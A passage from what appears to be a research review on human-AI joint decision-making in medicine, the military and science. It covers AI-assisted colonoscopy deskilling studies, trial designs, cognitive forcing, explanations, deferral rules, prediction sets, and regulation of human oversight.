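Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. Berger and colleagues re-analyzed the 74 studies in the main meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others reported an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with whatever people had learned by the end.

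Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback (95% credible interval −0.28 to 0.34) and −0.17 without it (−0.37 to 0.00). The difference came mainly from experiments in which the AI explained its answers, where average synergy was negative without feedback and positive with it. In experiments without explanations, there was slight evidence against any effect of feedback.

Feedback and explanations may work better together because feedback can show which kinds of explanation accompany correct answers. Suppose a program gives a reason with every yes-or-no answer about a scan. Half of its answers are based on the shape of a patch, and 90% of these are right. The other half are based on brightness, and only 40% of these are right. A radiologist who sees the reasons but never learns the correct answers can't tell which reason is more reliable. One who learns the correct answers but sees no reasons finds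 out only that the program is right 65% of the time. With both, she can learn to follow the program on shape and reverse its answer on brightness, which would make her right 75% of the time even without using her own knowledge of radiology.

She might notice a gap that wide within 30 cases. But to tell a reason that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, she would need about 100 cases of each by the usual statistical standard.

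Another weakness of the comparison between studies is that one study of beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions supplied at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. Berger and colleagues also looked at case-by-case data from three studies, which show learning more directly. People followed the AI more over time when it was better than they were, but only if the task gave them useful signals about when to follow it.

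### Did Polish doctors get worse at working without AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced one such program, Olympus's ENDO-AID, in late 2021. From then on, the program switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

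The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The drop remained after the researchers corrected for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, but the clinics had no record of why 37% of patients were examined. The researchers also did not know how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation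 or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

The results with AI also give some reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect their results with AI to be better than their old results without it. A change in the patients would explain why both later rates were low, but so would a drop in attention that persisted when the doctors used AI.

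The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had a drop of 12.1 points. At the other three clinics combined, the drop was 4.5 points, calculated from the published counts, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates at the clinics that started high may have fallen back towards the average.

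If the drop was real, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the program pointing things out. That would not be a loss of skill in the usual sense, and three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on.

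van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest a more favourable explanation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as making sure that they see the whole bowel wall. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed without AI decline. It proposes that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. However, the Polish data don't show that the doctors improved at anything else. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

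### What happened when doctors stopped using AI?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with a program called GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

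| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds is outside that range. The less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the analysis allows for who did the examinations (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment they seem to have kept part of it, but the three who had started with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

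The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, so the decline may have been mainly in small growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that tiny adenomas also make up much of what AI helps doctors find.

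A three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rates. Doctors who began with high rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, calls this robust evidence against deskilling but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill caused by using it.

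### Do trainees acquire the skill?

The editorial reports that the decline in the Polish study mainly affected less experienced doctors, but that study included no beginners. Other studies show that beginners do better while the AI is on. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (2025), five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 patients with AI and 27.2% of 81 patients without it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomized trial from 2026, also found a benefit for junior doctors.

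These results measure what trainees can do with AI, not what they have learned from it. With AI, the five trainees had a higher detection rate than any of the four experienced doctors in the same study. A supervisor who saw only that figure might conclude the trainees needed no more teaching, although they found about half as much without AI.

The Norwegian trial comes closer to testing what doctors learn, and its less experienced group kept no clear gain. But those doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining, so they had learned the basics without AI. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that people who train with AI will learn to look for its marks instead of growths. Budzyń and his co-authors reply that the evidence on training is still scarce.

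Failure to acquire a skill is also harder to detect than the loss of one. Suppose a trainee learns with AI, and her adenoma detection rate when working alone rises from 15% to 25% of patients. She appears to be making good progress, and only a comparison with similar trainees who learned without AI could show that she would otherwise have reached 35%.

### Command judgement

Military writers have a similar worry about officers. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from what the Prussian general and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confusing situation quickly and see what matters. They argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice at judging for themselves. Officers who routinely defer to an AI's recommendations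 get less of that practice, and may then lack the ability when they need it most, such as when an enemy is feeding false information to the system.

They add that the problem could spread beyond individuals. If many commanders use similar AI systems, they may all overlook the same things, and fewer people will think differently enough to notice. Their proposed remedies include having officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, training them to challenge recommendations, and keeping methods that work without AI.

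This argument is not based on measurements of officers' judgement. It is strongest for work in which officers learn by handling the evidence themselves. Someone who spends hours comparing old and new satellite images learns how a target record can go wrong, but loses that chance to learn when software prepares the list in minutes.

However, practice doesn't reliably produce good judgement unless people find out whether they were right. The clinicians in Meehl's comparisons had plenty of practice and still did no better than simple formulas. Officers often don't learn whether a decision was right, so the experience that AI removes may have taught them less than the argument assumes. AI could even give them more useful practice, such as many simulated battles with feedback after each one. An academy could test this by randomly assigning cadets to plan exercises with or without AI for a term.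 All the cadets would then plan an exercise without AI, using intelligence that is partly false.

### How to measure changes over time

A one-session experiment can't show much of this, and Berger and colleagues report that 332 of the meta-analysis's 370 effect sizes came from such experiments. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of AI assistance dealt with changes in behaviour. They define four effects, each comparing the results of the same decision under two histories of AI use. The last column gives an invented example in which doctors are right 80% of the time if they have never had AI, 88% when they first get it, 84% with it after months of use and 76% if they then lose it.

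| Effect | History of interest | Compared with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every decision so far | never any AI | +4 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time now | never any AI | +8 points |
| Habituation | AI on every decision so far | AI for the first time now | −4 points |
| Skilling | AI on every decision until now, but not on this one | never any AI | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session experiment would measure roughly the immediate gain of 8 points and miss the later losses. Early harm followed by improvement would suggest that people need practice with the AI before they use it on real cases. A negative habituation effect could mean that people have begun either to follow the AI too readily or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

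The skilling effect covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. For the trainee who reached 25% instead of 35%, the effect is −10 percentage points, although her results never fell. The Polish and Norwegian studies were attempts to measure something like this effect, but they compared doctors with their own past performance instead of with doctors who had never used AI.

Many trials randomly switch the AI on or off for each decision. The people in such a trial never work entirely with or without AI, so it tends to give a biased estimate of the global effect. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more likely to agree with an AI as they use it more. In a long trial, the estimate is then too low by

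(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

Here p is the share of decisions made with AI, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the chance of agreeing with it. If p is 50%, μ is 80% and β is 20 percentage points, the estimate is 6 points too low, because people who see the AI half the time develop only half the habit of agreeing with it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials err in the other direction. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on the days without it, the trials will make AI look more helpful than it is.

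A trial can avoid this by giving some people AI throughout and others none, as the trials at Penda did. This design measures the global effect efficiently, but it can't separate the other three. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend a "stepped double wedge" design, which adds people who start using AI at different times and people who stop at different times. Comparing people who have just stopped using AI with people who never had it gives the skilling effect.

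The design needs many participants. A trial with twelve monthly steps would have 24 groups. In simulations of the model above, when β was 20 points, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than switching the AI for each decision. When β was 5 points, it needed about 3,700. The Polish study had 19 doctors and the Norwegian one had 13. Colleagues may also influence each other, in which case researchers would have to assign whole clinics to each group.

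Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the AI gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. But a language model writes long answers that depend on the user's prompt, and its developer may update it several times a year. If people's results with the model change after an update, researchers can't easily tell whether the people or the model changed. This problem is smaller when people are tested without AI.

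## Which ways of arranging the work improve joint decisions?

Without changing the people or the AI, an organization can decide who answers first, how the AI's advice is presented, which cases a person sees and what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Some of these arrangements help people judge the AI's advice, while others replace that judgment with a fixed rule.

### Who should answer first?

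A doctor who gives her own answer before seeing the AI's (human-first) should be less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, but the extra step takes time. If she sees the AI's answer first (AI-first), she may work faster and learn of a disease she wouldn't have considered, but she may also stop looking for alternatives.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders, human-first and AI-first. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors worked on the six written cases from the earlier GPT-4 diagnosis trial, with the same scoring. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case and then listed its diagnoses beside the doctor's, noting who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The human-first doctors saw this comparison automatically, while the AI-first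 doctors could choose whether to see it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Human-first doctors, after seeing the AI's output | 82% |
| AI-first doctors | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The chest X-ray experiment also found no evidence that order affected accuracy, and neither order produced synergy. Better scores are therefore not a reason to choose human-first.

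The 75% comes from the human-first doctors' first answers, before they looked at each case again. A second look can help without any AI, as it did in the ALLIANCE trial. The AI-first doctors' lead of about 10 points over those first answers is therefore better evidence that the system helped than any gain the human-first doctors made on their second look.

Doctors with ordinary GPT-4 scored 76% in the earlier trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their system's design. Their doctors' greater experience with AI could explain some or all of it, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. No group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, so we can't separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

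The human-first arrangement also had an unexpected flaw. Although the doctors answered independently, their answers influenced GPT-4's. Doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes an instruction telling GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering those answers. Yet in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers. Software could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answers until the model had finished its own analysis.

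### Making people think before they see the advice

Asking people for an answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, which aims to reduce overreliance by interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think instead of accepting whatever seems plausible. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

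Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three forcing designs gave similar results. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
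| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing undid almost half of the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also seems to have made them follow less of the correct advice, which is why the overall scores are almost the same. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The threshold is uncertain because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages. A hospital might still accept a small loss of accuracy if forcing prevented the most dangerous mistakes.

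People also found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. Those who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software based on staff preference could end up with the version that protects staff least from the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helps people who enjoy mental effort more than others, but the evidence depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient by 21 points among people who enjoy mental effort and by 17 among the rest. The gap is clearer when the replacement also had to be right (9 points compared with 3), but almost everyone failed to get both right.

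The button is probably the weakest of the three designs in a clinic, judging by Penda's experience with the first version of AI Consult.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation should let people reject advice that rests on bad reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with AI systems about as accurate as their users, so that the two together could do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission test questions. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

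Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw the words or sentences that best supported the answer, and others saw the best evidence for the opposite answer as well. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Both results show synergy, but the explanation did not increase it. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

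Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed low-confidence advice less often, as intended, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. After rejecting an answer, they still had to find the right one themselves.

These participants learned after every case whether they had been right, but they did about as well without explanations as with them. This weakens the earlier suggestion that explanations work better with feedback.

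Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the explanation revealed the AI's mistake. Hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, between April 2022 and January 2023, 226 clinicians received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

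Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points with an ordinary model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a biased model without explanations. Adding explanations to the biased model reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out why the model might be using it and realize that it wasn't evidence of pneumonia. A written warning that the model was relying on the patient's age would have been easier to use, but someone would first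 have had to discover the bias.

Later work on highlighted images has also shown no clear benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Across many experiments, explanations have likewise had no significant effect on average. An explanation seems most likely to help when the user can check it against something else, such as a quoted passage in a patient's file.

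### Letting a rule choose who decides

Deferral avoids both overreliance and underreliance by not giving people advice. A trained rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person, who works without seeing the AI's answer. To train the rule, a hospital needs past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer. In an invented example with 1,000 scans, the rule compares the AI with the clinicians at each level of the AI's score.

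| AI's score | Scans | AI right | Clinicians right | Who decides in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 600 | 594 | 570 | AI |
| 21–70 | 250 | 175 | 215 | Clinician |
| 71–100 | 150 | 141 | 132 | AI |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 917 | |

The AI alone is right 91.0% of the time and the clinicians 91.7%. If each group of scans goes to either the AI or the clinicians, depending on which did better on that group, the total correct rises to 950, or 95.0%, and the clinicians read only a quarter of the scans. The gain depends on the AI's score showing where the AI is weak. If the clinicians had been better at every score, all the scans would have gone to them.

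Google DeepMind and Google Research developed such a system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), and tested it on past mammograms from a British screening programme (Google DeepMind, 2023). Compared with the usual double reading, CoDoC would have cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' work by 66% without missing a larger share of cancers. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false alarms by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

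These results were calculated from old records, so no clinician has actually worked under the deferral rule. Clinicians who did would receive mostly ambiguous scans, which might change how they read them. The calculations for AI-sorted breast screening have the same problem. Under deferral, doctors also never see the broken-leg cases, in which the AI is confident but the patient's file would have changed a doctor's mind.

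The rule can also go out of date when the software or the patients change. Once the AI handles all the low-scoring scans, the hospital stops collecting clinicians' decisions on them and can no longer tell whether the AI or the clinicians judge them better. To find out, it would have to keep sending a random sample to clinicians, which uses up some of the time saved.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, to combine deferral and advice. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would spare confident clinicians from bad advice. But a clinician who is confident and wrong would get no help, so the plan depends on how well clinicians recognize when they might be wrong.

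### Narrowing the choice to a short list

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time. It is useful when a case has many possible answers and a single suggestion would hide the AI's uncertainty. The usual method, conformal prediction, can turn almost any model's scores into such lists.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and who played no part in training the model. To get lists that are right 90% of the time, it would:

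1. Record the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the tenth lowest, say 12%.
3. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

The model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 12% for 90 of the 99 past patients. If new patients come from the same population, a list of every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12% will include the true one at least 90% of the time on average. The list is generally longer when the model is less certain. For one patient, the model might give 55% to a blood clot in the lung, 25% to pneumonia, 15% to heart failure and 5% to everything else, so her doctor sees the first three. For another patient, it might give 93% to pneumonia, so the doctor sees only that.

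A doctor who must choose from the list can't be right more often than the list includes the true diagnosis. If the list includes it for 90% of patients, and she then picks correctly 95% of the time, she will be right on 85.5% of patients. Lists that include it for 99% of patients raise that limit but are longer. If she picks correctly from them only 84% of the time, she will be right on about 83% of patients.

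The 90% is also only an average. The overall figure would still be 90% if the lists were right 92% of the time for the 95% of patients with common diseases, but only 52% of the time for the 5% with rare diseases. The guarantee may fail altogether at a hospital with different patients.

Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested prediction sets on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024). People labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the AI's list than when they could also choose a label outside it, evidently because they rejected too many good lists. But they had only the image to go on, whereas a doctor may know a fact that rules out the whole list. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), by Dongping Zhang and colleagues, found that these lists were no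 better than simpler displays on easy images but had some advantage on images unlike those the AI had learned from.

### Combining independent answers

People and AI can also answer separately, with a rule combining their answers, as in the neuroscience study that weighted each answer by confidence. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on open-ended diagnoses, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform, 40,762 answers from doctors, and five language models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large.

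Each doctor or model gave one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood. A program matched different names for the same disease using a standard medical dictionary. It then scored every diagnosis:

score = sum of (weight of the source / rank on its list)

The program learned the weights from some of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

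Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and lists a lung clot, then pneumonia. Model A has a weight of 1.2 and lists pneumonia, heart failure, then a lung clot. Model B has a weight of 1 and lists heart failure, then a lung clot. Each diagnosis gets the weight divided by its rank on each list, so the lung clot scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, pneumonia 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and heart failure 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The lung clot comes first in the combined list, although only the doctor ranked it first.

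Mixed groups of doctors and models did better at diagnosis than individual doctors, single models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding doctors still helped because doctors and models made different errors. Models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual doctors named it in 30–38% of those cases.

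The comparison of longer lists is slightly unfair to doctors, who could stop after one diagnosis while the models had to give five. The models are also old, and doctors might add less to newer ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule than pooling, which needs several answers to every case. Under this rule, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

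In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the doctor on 80. Both are right on 72, and they disagree on 26. If a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time decides those 26, she gets about 21 right, which brings the total to about 93. This arrangement achieves synergy, since the total is higher than the AI's 90, without anyone having to judge the AI's advice.

Real errors overlap more than this. Berger and colleagues recombined answers from ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person.

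| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People who received advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Independent tie-breakers were right | 71% | 47% |

The tie-breakers settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, versus 52% for people who received advice. Overall, the tree was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the AI was also right in about 62% of the disagreements, so by these averages the tree did no better than always following the AI. It improved on advice mainly by correcting people's tendency to rely too little on the AI.

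The tree also uses more labour, since it needed a tie-breaker in 22–49% of cases. A fairer test would give the people who receive advice a second opinion just as often. The tree's performance also depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill, and it did worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants. Berger and colleagues suggest that a hospital could save its most experienced doctors for the disagreements.

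#### Why does independence matter more than discussion?

Agreement is weaker evidence if one party has seen the other's answer. Suppose the AI in the example sees the doctor's answer first and switches to it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. The second doctor still settles 80% of the remaining disagreements correctly.

| Out of 100 cases | AI answers independently | AI sees the doctor's answer |
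|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 74 | 87 |
| Wrong agreements | 2 | 11 |
| Disagreements sent to the second doctor | 26 | 13 |
| Final answers right | 93 | 86 |

Nine mistakes that would have gone to the second doctor no longer do, because the first doctor and the AI now agree on those cases. Their more frequent agreement also makes them seem to work together better. In the Everett trial, GPT-4 tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses, which could hide mistakes in the same way.

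Discussion is still useful when one party knows something the other doesn't. If the radiologist mentions that her patient had an operation, the AI can take the scar into account. This discussion is safer after both have recorded an answer, so that any disagreement is preserved even if one of them gives in.

People's errors are still correlated when they work separately, because they often have the same training and find the same cases hard. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that people without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 75.6% of the time. Participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors, and voting helped them more. AI advice can therefore make a group's errors more varied, perhaps because it corrects the mistakes that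 most people make.

### Which arrangement suits which work?

The table matches each arrangement to the conditions in which it is most likely to help.

| Arrangement | Error it targets | Conditions that suit it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | The person has evidence of her own, and the AI doesn't see her answer first | Extra time |
| AI-first | Overlooked possibilities | The AI is at least as accurate as the person, and time is short | No independent human answer |
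| Cognitive forcing | Accepting wrong advice without thought | The AI is often wrong, or its mistakes are very harmful, and the person can solve the case | Slower work, and less use of right advice |
| Explanations | Accepting advice based on bad reasons | The person can check the reasons against other evidence | More trust in wrong advice |
| Deferral | Misjudging advice in either direction | Many past cases with known answers show where the AI is better and where people are | Nobody checks the AI's share of cases |
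| Prediction sets | False certainty about a single answer | There are many possible answers, and new cases resemble past ones | The right answer is sometimes missing |
| Independent answers combined by rule | Failing to use right advice | People and the AI make different errors, and skilled people can settle disagreements | More staff time, and shared errors go unnoticed |

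## When should the human have the final word?

Every way of dividing work between people and AI gives one or the other the final word on each case. A doctor who gives her own answer before seeing the AI's output still decides every case, while a deferral rule lets the AI decide some of them. Accuracy is one reason to prefer one arrangement to another, but there are others that accuracy figures don't measure.

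### Three positions

The argument that a human should always decide is strongest when a mistake can't be undone and falls on someone who never accepted the risk. The family of a person killed in a strike can demand an explanation from the commander, and a court can punish him, but they can't do either to a ranking program. People also notice things that nobody has turned into data. According to Military Times, a congressional hearing in September 2026 opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. The American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom and were celebrating his wedding.

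People tell this story because Ellison was right. The captain of the USS Vincennes also had the final word, but he shot down an airliner that his ship's data correctly showed was climbing.

The argument for letting an AI decide where it is measurably better is that bad overrides harm people. Suppose an AI alone would miss 10 cancers in 10,000 scans, while doctors who can override it would miss 14 and raise just as many false alarms. Four more patients would then miss an early diagnosis if the doctors had the final word. Some clinics already let software decide a narrow question. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and recommends whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, has argued that makers of such systems should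 accept liability for the systems' errors. But a test can show that an AI is better only on the kinds of cases it includes, and for many military decisions nobody has a test with known answers.

The third position divides authority by type of case. An AI might settle whether a scan shows a bleed, while the doctor and patient decide whether to operate. This avoids applying one rule to very different decisions, but someone has to classify each case first, and a misclassified case goes to the wrong decision-maker. If a military database lists a school as a base, as happened in Minab, a rule that reserves decisions about schools for people won't protect that school.

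### What accuracy can't settle

People often give, as their first reason for keeping a human in charge, that the human knows facts the AI can't see. This is an argument about accuracy, so a hospital can test it. If a radiologist's knowledge of a patient's old operation helps her, her overrides of the AI will be right more often than wrong.

Some medical decisions depend on the patient's values as well as on accurate predictions. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that an operation will give a patient two more years of life on average but has a one in ten chance of leaving him unable to speak. Two patients could accept that forecast and make opposite choices without either being mistaken. The patient has the final word, because a competent adult can refuse treatment that both the doctor and the AI recommend. A doctor who overrides the AI without asking the patient hasn't protected his right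 to choose.

Commanders also have to make choices that a correct forecast doesn't settle. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that a lawful strike can divide a coalition or lead a local community to stop providing intelligence. An AI might predict these effects, but someone has to weigh them against the military gain.

Somebody must answer for a decision, though it needn't be the person who handles each case. A hospital director who lets software clear low-risk scans can answer for that policy. But the responsible person must have been able to change the outcome. An analyst who has 20 seconds to approve a target can be named in an inquiry, but he has little control over what happens.

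In science, the human's final word matters more for deciding what to do next than for deciding what is true. Other researchers can challenge a published result whether a person or an AI produced it, but a laboratory still has to choose which experiments to fund and which are too dangerous to run.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organizations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

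These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a new law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built solely for scientific research, so of the three settings it will mostly affect medicine.

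The American rule for medicine is narrower and determines which decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption, which comes from a 2016 law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must be intended to let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so programs that read mammograms remain devices.

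The FDA relaxed one condition in its 2026 guidance. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments, but according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules if software gives only one clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that software for time-critical decisions may still fail the test of independent review, although the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". The current version of the guidance dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

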